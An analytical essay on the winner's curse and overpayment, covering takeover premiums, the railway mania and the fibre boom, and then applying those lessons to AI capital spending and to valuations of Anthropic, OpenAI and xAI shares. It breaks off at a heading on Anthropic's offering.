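A takeover premium is the percentage by which an offer exceeds the target's earlier share price. The starting date matters because rumours often push the price up before the announcement. Suppose a share trades at $50 eight weeks before a bid and $55 the day before, and the buyer offers $71. The premium is 42% on the earlier price and 29% on the later one. In *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests*, De Bodt, Cousin and Roll (2018) found an average premium of 42%, using the eight-week measure, for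 1,935 American takeovers between 1994 and 2014.

Paying a premium that large can still be a good deal. Suppose a company pays $14 billion for one that the stock market values at $10 billion, a 40% premium. If merging them adds $6 billion in value through lower costs and extra sales, the buyer gains $2 billion. If it adds only $1 billion, the buyer loses $3 billion. The market may also have undervalued the target.

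### Roll's hubris hypothesis

In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, Roll (1986) asked what would happen if stock markets priced companies correctly and mergers created no value. A potential buyer's valuation of a target would then be the market price plus an error. If the error is negative, the buyer thinks the shares cost more than they are worth and doesn't bid, so outsiders see bids only from buyers who overvalued the target.

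Suppose valuations of the $10 billion target are equally likely to fall anywhere between $7 billion and $13 billion. Those above the market price average $11.5 billion, so the companies that consider bidding have overvalued the target by an average of 15%, even though all the valuations together are right on average. This is a winner's curse with only one bidder, because the market price acts as a rival bid. A rational buyer would take its disagreement with the market as a sign that it was probably wrong. Roll thought that hubris stopped managers from doing this, and that most of them made too few takeovers to learn from experience.

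The hypothesis predicts that the announcement of a bid raises the total value of the target's shares and lowers that of the buyer's by about the same amount. The combined value of the two companies should stay the same, or fall slightly because of legal and banking fees. If the bid fails and no other buyer appears, the target's shares should return to their old level.

In de Bodt and colleagues' data, targets gained an average of 22.5% and buyers lost 1.4% in the three days around the announcement, after adjusting for market movements. Both results fit Roll's prediction. But the two companies' combined value rose by 1.8%, so investors expected the average merger to create value, which counts against the strict version of the hypothesis. Buyers could still be overpaying if the premium they pay exceeds the value the merger creates.

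Some of the combined gain may not come from merging. *Cash is King* (2011) found that a bid reveals important information about what the target is worth on its own. Ulrike Malmendier, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi (2016) found that after failed bids, targets of cash offers stayed about 15% above their earlier value, while targets of share offers fell back to it. The cash bidders had apparently noticed that the market price was too low, and Roll's argument assumes that this does not happen.

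### A few enormous losses

*Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz, 2005) added up the changes in buyers' market value around takeover announcements. Between 1998 and 2001, buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with 1.6 cents per dollar in the 1980s.

Of the 4,136 deals, 87 (about 2%) accounted for $397 billion of losses, and the other buyers gained a combined $157 billion. The typical buyer therefore did nothing disastrous, and the total depends heavily on how one interprets those 87 deals.

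The buyers in those deals had extremely high share prices. When such a company announces an enormous purchase, investors may conclude that its own growth is slowing, and its shares can fall even if the price is fair. A buyer's shares can also fall when it is defending itself against a rival. Akdogu's *Value-Maximizing Managers, Value-Increasing Mergers and Overbidding* (2011) models companies that buy technology partly to keep it from a competitor. Suppose a target is worth $5 billion to a company that would lose $3 billion if a rival bought it. Paying $7 billion leaves the company $2 billion worse off than before the target came up for sale, but $1 billion better off than if the rival had won.

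Allowing for this kind of news can reverse the result. De Bodt and colleagues cite the economist Wang, who in 2015 separated the effect of the deal from what its announcement reveals about the buyer and estimated that acquisitions create more than 13% in value for the average buyer. Neither this estimate, which depends on a detailed model of what would have happened otherwise, nor the 1.4% fall is decisive.

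### Payment in overvalued shares

A buyer that pays with its own shares can gain even when its offer looks too high, because the shares may be overvalued. Suppose the market values a company at $100 billion, but its managers know it is worth only $50 billion. It issues $30 billion of new shares to buy a company whose true value is $20 billion, and the merger creates no value. The buyer's original shareholders now own 77% of a combined company worth $70 billion. Their stake is worth about $54 billion, compared with $50 billion without the deal. The target's owners were offered a 50% premium, but the shares they received are worth about $16 billion, almost $4 billion less than the company they sold.

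When investors discover the truth, the buyer's shares fall by 46%, rather than the 50% they would have fallen without the acquisition. The deal reduced the loss, even though the fall looks like the result of a terrible acquisition. In January 2000, shortly before technology shares collapsed, the internet company AOL announced that it would buy the media group Time Warner for $165 billion in shares. AOL's shareholders may have been lucky to exchange part of their company for Time Warner's assets before the collapse, although the merger became notorious.

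*Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* (Savor and Lu, 2009) examines deals that failed for outside reasons, such as a regulator's objection. Companies that had offered shares did much worse over the following years if the deal failed than if it succeeded, but companies that had offered cash did not. This fits the idea that overvalued companies benefit from paying in shares while the price is high.

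It is less clear whether buyers do this deliberately. In *Are Bidder-Initiated Takeovers Opportunistic?*, Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2026) found that buyers are more likely to pay in shares when the target is well informed about the buyer's true value. A buyer trying to pass off overpriced shares would prefer a poorly informed seller. Buyers also have an innocent reason to pay in shares, because the target's owners then bear part of the loss if their company turns out to be worth less than they claimed.

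### Whether competition makes overpayment worse

Buyers who ignore the winner's curse should do worse when they face more rivals. Rivals are hard to count because most of the competition happens before a deal becomes public. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Inside the Black Box of Private Merger Negotiations* (2019) describes the resulting puzzle that premiums have been high since 1990 even though few targets attract a second public bid.

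Boone and Mulherin (2008), in *Do auctions induce a winner's curse?*, collected data on this private stage. They had earlier found that about half of large American targets in the 1990s held an auction among several bidders, while the rest negotiated with one. They compared buyers' returns in the two kinds of sale, allowing for the possibility that a deal's attractiveness affects how much competition it draws. Competition made no significant difference to returns and did not harm the companies' later operating performance. Buyers did no worse when the target's value was more uncertain. On average they roughly broke even, which Boone and Mulherin attributed to ordinary competition for targets.

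Finding no fall in returns is good evidence against a simple winner's curse. A fall would have been ambiguous, because even buyers who correct perfectly for the curse should earn less against more rivals, as in the earlier five-bidder example. De Bodt and colleagues object that negotiated sales are not free of the curse, since a buyer negotiating alone still has to worry that another bidder will appear. *Negotiauctions* adds that many sales mix auctions and negotiation, which would make any difference between them harder to detect.

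The evidence for privately held targets is less reassuring. *Winner's Curse in Acquisitions* (2017) found signs of a winner's curse that grew worse when there were more potential bidders or when buyers had poorer information. An earlier study by Moeller and her colleagues, summarised in NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, found that the average buyer of a private company gained. Both results can be right if buyers of private companies usually get a good price but lose that advantage when many others are interested. Buyers of private companies also have to rely more on their own estimates because there is no market price.

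### Whether buyers could have offered less

A buyer can make a profit and still overpay if a lower offer would have served it better. De Bodt, Cousin and Roll, who include the author of the hubris hypothesis, tested for this directly. They wrote a buyer's expected gain as

p × G + (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the deal goes through, G is the buyer's gain if it does, and F is the effect on the buyer if it fails, with G and F measured as percentages of the buyer's value. A higher premium raises p and lowers G. At the best premium, a small increase should do as much good as harm:

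(change in p) × (G − F) + p × (change in G) = 0

They estimated that raising the premium by ten percentage points reduced G by about 0.6 percentage points and raised p by about half a percentage point. The average p was 87% and the average G was −1.6%. They took one estimate of F, −6.4%, from a study of deals that failed for outside reasons. With these figures, the ten extra points cost the buyer about 0.52% of its value and brought a benefit of about 0.03%. The average buyer would have done better by offering less, even under a larger estimate of the cost of failure.

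The weak point is the estimated effect of the premium on p, the chance of success. For the two sides to balance, ten points of premium would have to raise p by about 11 percentage points, or by 3.4 with the larger cost of failure. The estimate of half a point seems far below either figure. But it comes from announced bids, and a target's board can reject a low offer privately, so that it is never announced. Offering less may therefore be riskier than the estimate implies.

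De Bodt and colleagues also applied the test to 545 failed bids to work out why buyers overbid. They found no significant overbidding, as one would expect if the losers had corrected for the winner's curse and the winners had not. But self-interested managers who overpay would also tend to win, leaving more careful bidders among the losers, so the result is only weak evidence for a winner's curse.

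### Comparing winners with losers

Announcement returns reflect only what investors think in the first few days. Researchers can instead follow the buyer's shares for several years, but then they have to compare the buyer with companies that made no acquisition, which may differ from it in ways the data do not show.

*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) makes a better comparison, between companies that bought a target and companies that almost bought the same one. It examines close contests between public companies and uses the losers' later returns to estimate how the winners would have done if they had lost. The two groups had similar profitability and market valuations, and their shares had moved closely together for the three years before the merger. Over the next three years, the losers' shares outperformed the winners' by 24%. An earlier version of the paper reported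 a gap of 14% in an international sample.

Announcement returns did not reveal the problem. Payment in overvalued shares does not explain the losses, because they were large in deals paid for in cash, after which the winners had more debt. The method also fits the choice a bidder faces, since the alternative to winning is often that a rival gets the target.

But the 24% gap is probably too large to be explained by overpayment alone. In de Bodt and colleagues' sample, the average target was 27% of the buyer's size and the average premium was 42%. At those averages, a buyer that got nothing for the premium would lose less than 12% of its value. Targets in close contests may be larger relative to their buyers, but much of the gap could still come from debt or from the difficulty of running the merged company. Close public contests are also unusual, so the result may not apply to a friendly deal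 with one serious buyer.

Heitz (2022), in *The Long-Run Effects of Losing Failed Bank Auctions*, made a similar comparison using confidential records of who had bid for failed American banks. Investors welcomed the purchases, but over three years, winners whose deals included a government promise to absorb about 80% of losses earned 19.8% less than the losing bidders. The gap was unrelated to the number of bidders, so Heitz concluded that it did not fit a winner's curse, although it would have looked much like one without the bidding records.

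### Which takeovers are likelier to be overpaid

Among 805 deals with enough data on the buyer's governance, de Bodt and colleagues found more overbidding when the buyer had recently performed well, when its chief executive was hard to remove, when the target was large relative to the buyer, and when both companies were in the same industry. Buyers that already owned a stake in the target overbid less, as did buyers with more debt, perhaps because lenders limited their spending. Technology companies overbid more than others, but the difference disappeared after accounting for how well shareholders could control managers.

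Experience seems to help, as *Acquisition experience and the winner's curse* found that winners of contested deals did better if they had made acquisitions before. The role of uncertainty is disputed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Investment Banks' Disagreement over Valuation Contributes to the Winner's Curse* (2021) argues that buyers are more likely to overpay when valuers disagree more about a target's value, as the theory predicts. Boone and Mulherin, however, found that uncertainty did not harm buyers.

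### The data that AI deals would require

To repeat the comparison of winning and losing bidders for AI acquisitions, researchers would need to know who made serious offers, how much they offered and when they dropped out. Public companies in the United States describe the sale process in their filings before a merger, but a private start-up usually publishes nothing. The seller and its bankers would have the records, as the government had them for the failed banks.

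The losers would also have to resemble the winners before the deal, which is a hard condition to meet when a hyperscaler outbids a much smaller AI developer. And because the same few companies bid repeatedly, the loser of one contest may win another a few months later and stop being a useful comparison.

Share prices would often be too crude a measure, as they were for Vodafone's 3G licence. Overpaying by $2 billion would cost a company worth $3 trillion less than 0.1% of its value. For large buyers, researchers would do better to compare the winner's and loser's results in the relevant products, such as their revenue from coding tools. The original method would suit smaller public buyers, but it needs many cases. If the gap between winner and loser had a standard deviation of 60 percentage points across contests, researchers would need about 50 independent contests to have an 80% chance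 of detecting an average gap of 24 points.

Even a clear gap would not establish its cause. To identify a winner's curse, researchers would need the valuations each bidder wrote down before making its offer and any correction it made for the likelihood that the winning bidder had overestimated the value.

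## What railway and telecom booms show

Takeover studies compare one buyer with another, so they are poor at detecting a mistake that every buyer makes. The British railway boom of the 1840s and the American long-distance fibre-optic boom of 1996 to 2002 are more useful for that. Both technologies succeeded, but many investors lost heavily.

### Britain's Railway Mania

Railway promoters needed Parliament's approval before they could force landowners to sell. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament approved 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the government's entire budget was about £50 million. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts railway spending at more than 7% of GDP.

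Promoters hired "traffic takers", who counted the existing traffic on nearby roads and canals and forecast a line's revenue from it. This had worked very well for the lines of the 1830s, but by the 1840s some of the forecasts were absurd. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, quotes a railway manager's story about a traffic taker who counted the sheep at a country fair and assumed that as many would travel every day of the year. The traffic taker then doubled or tripled the number for "development" and concluded that the line would pay 15% from sheep alone.

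The larger mistake was that hardly anyone added the forecasts together. British railways had revenue of £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors' plans required revenue of about £60 million by the early 1850s, which would have been more than 10% of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

Railway investors were right about the eventual size of Britain's network but expected it decades too soon. They predicted 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851, and the network peaked at about 24,000 in the early 1920s. The delay was enough to ruin the investment, because £1 that arrives 30 years late is worth only 23p to someone who needs a return of 5% a year.

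The share index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) fell by two-thirds between August 1845 and April 1850. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that first sold for £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. Subscribers to a new line paid a 10% deposit, much as NextWave did for its spectrum, but they remained liable for the rest, so they could not walk away and lose only the deposit.

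Most of the money in Britain's railway boom came from individuals, and the lines kept running after the crash. People who bought railway shares near the bottom got them cheaply, because prices later recovered somewhat. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), the historian William Quinn says the crash did limited damage because banks had stayed out of the boom. He also says building the railways in a bubble left Britain with an inefficient network that still causes problems.

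### How irrational the railway investors were

Odlyzko blames a "collective hallucination". Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill both invested, even though the figures were public, they could easily have obtained them, and the calculations needed only ordinary arithmetic.

Campbell and Turner examined who subscribed to the new companies. Clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, provided 1.2% of the capital, while merchants provided 30.7%. The top 4% of subscribers provided half the money. Railway directors and promoters chose no better than other experienced investors, which counts against the idea that insiders were cheating the public. But one of the two subscriber lists covers only subscriptions of £2,000 or more, and some subscribers may have quickly sold their shares to less experienced people.

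These findings are consistent with Odlyzko's arithmetic, since experienced merchants can share a bad forecast. The disagreement is over whether a sensible investor could have avoided the error. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that investors were rational but short-sighted, because share prices reflected good forecasts of the next few dividends and poor forecasts of later ones. But dividends did not always come from profits. Harford recounts that George Hudson, the "railway king" whose companies included the one Brontë invested in, paid some of them out of newly raised capital.

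Another defence is that a new technology's shares can rise and then fall without anyone making a mistake. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, investors can no longer spread its risk, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested this in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* and found little evidence for it.

Odlyzko makes a strong case that the plans could not all succeed, but a weaker one that investors should have known this, partly because of his own research. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the earlier railway mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative yet profitable, so anyone who remembered the sceptics of that decade had some reason to ignore the sceptics of 1845.

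Railway investors' losses do not look mainly like a winner's curse. Campbell and Turner found that shares in established and new railways earned similar returns, excluding the first day of trading. Investors who held shares in an established railway and had not outbid anyone for a new route also lost money.

A winner's curse may still explain why some subscribers did worse than others. Businesspeople and investors who lived near a line tended to choose better projects than inexperienced investors. Suppose shares in one new line will gain £10 each and shares in another will lose £10 each. Local investors know this and apply only for the good shares, so an outsider who asks for 100 shares in each line gets 50 of the good ones and all 100 of the bad. He loses £500, although the two lines' shares break even on average.

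### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

The most influential forecast of the fibre boom, about how fast internet traffic would grow, was briefly true. Odlyzko estimates that monthly traffic on America's main internet links rose from about 16 terabytes at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling roughly every 112 days. From 1997 it doubled about once a year.

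In a mailing-list post, Odlyzko (2010) traced the history of the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. A white paper from the software company Inktomi attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNET, a large internet carrier. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998, citing Inktomi. UUNET's later claims were mostly about its network's capacity, not its traffic, and by late 2000 O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. Coffman and Odlyzko had published the lower figure for traffic in October 1998, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, but the 100-day claim continued to circulate.

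Companies also used it to make their case to investors. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth* that James Crowe, head of the fibre builder Level 3, discussed his company's third-quarter results with financial analysts in 2000. Crowe cited a doubling every three or four months as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

Odlyzko later asked network engineers what they had believed at the time. Newcomers and people at small companies tended to take the claim seriously because their own traffic was exploding. Veterans at large carriers knew by the late 1990s that it was false but did not say so publicly, some out of loyalty to colleagues and some because it helped them win bigger budgets. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko explained that the market was only doubling while AT&T's traffic was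 growing about fourfold, many staff seemed disappointed. He thought this was partly because an apparent fall in market share had been a good argument for more money.

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. It actually grew about 16-fold. Builders also applied the internet's growth rate to all long-distance traffic, although the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth.

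| Use of the network | Bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Bandwidth needed, end of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand therefore quadrupled, which matches Odlyzko's later estimate. Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity rose about 500-fold. If the 100-day claim had been true, the internet alone would have needed 2,500 times the bandwidth of the whole network in 1997, and Crowe would have been right about the shortage.

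### Who lost money on fibre

Over roughly five years, telecom companies spent more than $100 billion on the networks, equal to about 1% of one year's GDP. A co-founder of Level 3 recalled spending about $110 million a week. In June 2001 Deseret News reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use. Laying some spare fibre was sensible, because extra strands cost little once a company has dug the trench, but the fall in prices confirms that there was a glut. Gerena reports in *Beyond the Turmoil* that a fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002.

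The Dallas Fed found that shares in communications-equipment makers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001 and shares in long-distance carriers fell 65%, while regional phone companies suffered least. Level 3's shares eventually fell 95%. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the telecom industry's debt at $650 billion in 2001, and $14 billion of bonds had already defaulted that year. However, Odlyzko points out in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecom services was still rising.

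Some buyers benefited from the collapse. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company then bought a 61.5% stake for $250 million. Smaller carriers leased capacity cheaply. Much of the fibre lay unused for over a decade, until video streaming took up a good deal of it in the early 2010s.

Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, counted 19 national networks by 2001, almost all of them bankrupt a year later. He also tested whether companies had been racing to claim a position before their rivals. In such a race, when one company builds, others should be discouraged from building, whereas companies that want to keep their market share should match what their rivals build.

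Many companies had swapped or leased the right to use each other's routes. When Hogendorn included these shared miles, he found some evidence of a race, with small companies apparently discouraging large ones. The evidence was weaker for routes the companies owned. He concluded that companies had shared routes excessively but had not overbuilt.

That verdict seems too generous to the builders. Hogendorn counted miles of route, which do not reflect how many fibres a company laid along each route. Even by his measure, industry revenue per mile of owned route fell 39% between 1996 and 2001.

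Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, stress that new technology and deregulation had made forecasts highly uncertain, which is when a winner's curse should be worst. There are signs that the optimists built the most. Hogendorn's data show that AT&T added only 14% to its own routes between 1996 and 2001, while Level 3, Williams and Qwest together added about 44,000 miles. But AT&T already had a national network and needed less. The builders also weren't bidding for a single asset, since each could lay its own cable beside the others. Nearly every network lost money, which fits a shared forecasting error better than a winner's curse, as with Europe's 3G licences. A contest of the kind in the BIS model probably made the losses worse.

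### How far the comparison with AI holds

In October 2026 Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put that year's planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of up to $740 billion is a little over 2% of American GDP, though some of it is for purposes other than AI or will be spent outside America. Fibre never took nearly as large a share of GDP in a single year, but railways took a far larger one in 1847.

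Some of the growth in demand for AI is well documented. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That twelvefold rise happens to match almost exactly the yearly rate at which internet traffic was said to be growing during the telecom boom. But Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth had already slowed from about 144% to 47%, and one company's growth can include customers taken from rivals. A builder who assumed that the whole industry would keep growing twelvefold a year would repeat the fibre builders' mistake.

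AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than track or fibre. Global Finance quotes Mihir Kshirsagar's estimate that AI chips are useful for one to three years, although companies spread their cost over five or six. If $12 billion of chips last three years, they cost $4 billion a year, but an owner who assumes six years reports only $2 billion a year. IEEE ComSoc gives three to five years as the usual estimate, and old chips can still do less demanding work. The buildings and power connections should last much longer, so a later buyer could reuse them.

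Chips' short lifespan makes it costly to leave them idle, but it also limits how long a glut can last. If chips last four years and companies stopped buying them, about a quarter of the stock would go out of use each year.

There is no count of idle AI chips to compare with the 5% figure for fibre. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that capacity was scarce. But a shortage doesn't rule out a later glut. Odlyzko's engineers remembered a shortage of network capacity in 1997, only four years before most of the fibre was unused.

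The largest AI builders are financially stronger than the fibre companies were, but they can no longer pay for everything out of current profits. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta generated $451 billion in operating cash flow in 2024, and they plan to spend 64% more than that in 2026. Their cash flow has grown since 2024, yet The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow. Both have to cover the gap from savings, borrowing or new shares. The companies do not publish how much of their AI spending comes from each source, and their long-term contracts add obligations that are not counted in capital spending.

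A crash could also hurt suppliers most, as it did in telecoms. Odlyzko warns that Nvidia's order book could collapse if growth disappoints.

He is nevertheless unimpressed by the analogy between railways and AI, because people understood what railways were for. The uncertainty about what AI will do also makes it harder to prove that the spending cannot pay off. Railway investors needed revenue of more than 10% of Britain's GDP within a few years. The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that AI companies would need annual revenue of $2 trillion by 2030, which is less than 2% of world output. They probably need more now because spending plans have grown, but reaching that revenue is not obviously impossible, as it was for the railways.

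## Judging the price of shares in frontier AI companies

Adding up the railway companies' forecasts would have shown that they could not all come true. Investors can do a similar calculation for a single company by working out how much revenue and profit it would need to justify its share price.

### Working backwards from $965 billion

In *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) did this for the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. He assumed that shareholders need a return of 12% a year and that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment, will grow by 3% a year after 2030.

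At 12% a year, $965 billion has to become about $1,518 billion in four years. If free cash flow in 2030 is F, and it grows by 3% a year from then on, the company will be worth

F × 1.03/(0.12 − 0.03) ≈ 11.4 × F

F therefore has to be about $133 billion, which is near the top of Rolfes's range of $120 billion to $135 billion. Rolfes expects Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers (mostly computing), to be 40% to 50%. He thinks that would leave 30% to 35% of revenue as free cash flow, so Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

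The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If shareholders required a return of only 10% a year, the required cash flow would fall from $133 billion to $96 billion. Rolfes's own estimates of Anthropic's value ranged from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion. In his central scenario, with revenue of $250 billion to $350 billion, it was worth $550 billion to $875 billion. He therefore thought $965 billion was too high unless Anthropic did better than he expected.

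### How the requirement compares with results

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to SmartAsset. It took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reports $17.0 billion for the third quarter, a yearly rate of $68 billion. To reach Rolfes's range in 2030, revenue would have to grow from that rate by 52% to 63% a year, or about 11% to 13% a quarter. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, well ahead of the required pace, although Rolfes points out that no software company of this size has sustained that pace for four years. He also warns that Anthropic counts as revenue everything customers pay when they buy through a cloud company, including the cloud company's cut.

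Profit margins are less encouraging. Rolfes estimated from computing costs that Anthropic's gross margin rose from 29% in the first quarter to 44% in the second, and he named the third quarter as the real test. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in that quarter the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, after spending about $5 billion on short-term computing. Even if Anthropic could have earned the same revenue without any of that $5 billion, which is surely too generous an assumption, its operating margin would have been 26%, below the 30% to 35% that Rolfes's calculation requires. A company growing this fast would not normally have reached its long-run margin yet, so the gap is worth watching but does not refute his calculation.

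The required revenue has also risen with the share price. The table applies Rolfes's assumptions, with the same four years of growth, to later prices.

| Anthropic's valuation | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $965bn (May 2026 round) | $133bn | $380bn–$440bn |
| $1.5tn (November offering) | $206bn | $590bn–$690bn |
| $2.2tn (early December) | $302bn | $860bn–$1,010bn |

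An investor who owns shares in several AI developers should add up the revenue needed to justify their prices. On the same assumptions, OpenAI would need revenue of $490 billion to $570 billion to justify its October target valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic would together need $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion to justify their autumn prices. That is possible if AI becomes as important as their investors expect, but it leaves little room for one company to grow by taking the other's customers.

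The method leaves out the cash the company holds now and any it burns before 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand of the $141 billion it had raised, and it has since raised much more. That cash makes the shares worth more unless Anthropic spends it on computing that earns too little, and the company has already committed to spend far more than that on computing.

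### Why a valuation is not a bid for the whole company

Anthropic's $965 billion post-money valuation is based on the sale of about 6% of the company. Investors paid $589.01 a share in May, and the valuation multiplies that price by all the company's shares, including some not yet issued. Nobody offered to buy the whole company for that amount, and the valuation can overstate what it would sell for.

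Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists the terms for Anthropic's. If another company buys Anthropic, preferred shareholders can either get their original investment back before ordinary shareholders get anything, or convert each preferred share into one ordinary share.

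Suppose a preferred share costs $100. There is a 75% chance that ordinary shares will be worth $120, and a 25% chance that someone buys the company for a price that leaves them worth $20. The preferred share is worth $115 on average, because its owner gets $100 back if the company is sold at that low price, while the ordinary share is worth $95. Pricing every share as if it were preferred would overstate the company's value. William Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, estimated that the reported valuations of 135 American start-ups worth over $1 billion were 48% too high on average for this kind of reason. The error for Anthropic was probably much smaller, because its terms were standard and preferred shareholders' protection would have mattered only if the company's value had collapsed.

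A round can also include shares sold at several prices. Forge's figures for the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May include $3.57 billion of shares at $50.48 and $1.94 billion at $20.93. Those cheap shares brought in 8% of the money but made up 62% of the shares, so the average price across the round was about $246. The low prices match those of earlier rounds, which suggests that Anthropic was honouring old agreements. Amazon, for instance, had bought $8 billion of notes that could later convert into shares. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that helped lead the round, announced that investors had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier. So only part of the money came from investors who had newly judged the company to be worth $965 billion.

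Finally, a company's valuation can rise much faster than its share price, because the company keeps issuing new shares. By Forge's figures, Anthropic's valuation rose 4.2-fold between October 2023 and March 2025, but its price per share rose only 1.9-fold. The ratio of two valuations is therefore a poor measure of an investor's return. Earlier investors didn't necessarily lose out when the new shares were issued, since the company received money or work in exchange for them.

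### Which private buyers were ahead

Price per share gives a better answer. Share counts before and after the listing are consistent with Anthropic having split each share into ten, so the table divides the pre-split prices by ten. The last column uses a price of $119.68 from early December.

| Anthropic round | Price per share | After split | Valuation | Multiple of price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
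| Series C, May 2023 | $11.23 | $1.12 | $4.55bn | 107 |
| Series D, October 2023 | $30.00 | $3.00 | $14.55bn | 40 |
| Series E, March 2025 | $56.09 | $5.61 | $61.5bn | 21 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $140.97 | $14.10 | $183bn | 8.5 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $259.14 | $25.91 | $380bn | 4.6 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $589.01 | $58.90 | $965bn | 2.0 |
| Public offering, November 2026 | | $83.00 | $1.5tn | 1.4 |

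Everyone who had bought at these prices was ahead. Series H investors had doubled their money in six months, and were up about 25% even at the shares' lowest point in November. These are mostly paper gains, since the price would fall if large holders tried to sell at once.

OpenAI's prices per share are harder to compare because, until it restructured in October 2025, investors bought rights to its profits instead of ordinary shares. Its reported valuation rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in March 2025, $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion by June 2026. Investors who bought at $852 billion would have a paper gain if shares sold at OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, but OpenAI has already lowered that target once.

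The valuation of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, rose from $24 billion in May 2024 to about $50 billion that December and $230 billion in January 2026. In February SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took it over at a valuation of $250 billion, or $75.46 a share. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. At that valuation, early investors in xAI had made a large gain, but Musk controlled both companies, so competing bids did not set the price. Rolfes calculated that the $250 billion was 78 times xAI's annualised revenue, compared with 26 to 34 times for OpenAI and about 20 times for Anthropic.

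### Rock's model of share offerings

Everyone who buys shares in a public offering pays the same price, so no investor wins by bidding the most. *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (Kevin Rock, 1986) showed that less informed buyers can still suffer a winner's curse, because they receive more of the shares they apply for when the offering is bad than when it is good. This happened to the outsider who applied for shares in both a good and a bad railway line.

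Suppose a company offers 100 million shares that are equally likely to be worth $12 or $9. Informed investors know which it is. They order 300 million shares if the value is $12 and none if it is $9. Uninformed investors order 100 million either way. When the shares are worth $12, investors order four times as many as the company is offering, and everyone gets a quarter of their order. When the shares are worth $9, the uninformed investors get their full order.

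An uninformed investor who orders 100 shares in one good offering and 100 in one bad offering ends up with 25 good shares and 100 bad ones. If q is the fraction of an order that gets filled in a good offering, the average value of the shares received is

(q × 12 + 9)/(1 + q)

With q at one quarter, this comes to $9.60, although the average offering is worth $10.50 a share. Uninformed investors will keep applying only if the price is $9.60 or less, and companies need them because informed investors won't buy the bad offerings. At $9.60, shares gain 25% on the first day in good offerings and lose about 6% in bad ones, an average gain of just over 9%. Uninformed investors only break even because they get so few shares in the good offerings.

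Rock's model therefore explains why new shares tend to jump on their first day without making ordinary applicants rich. Singapore offered a good test because companies there allocated shares in oversubscribed offerings by lottery and published the odds. Francis Koh and Terry Walter (1989) found that the average first-day gain of 27% shrank to about 1% once they allowed for the chance of getting any shares.

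An investor should therefore treat a full allocation as bad news, and apply only when the expected discount is large enough to compensate.

### Anthropic's offering

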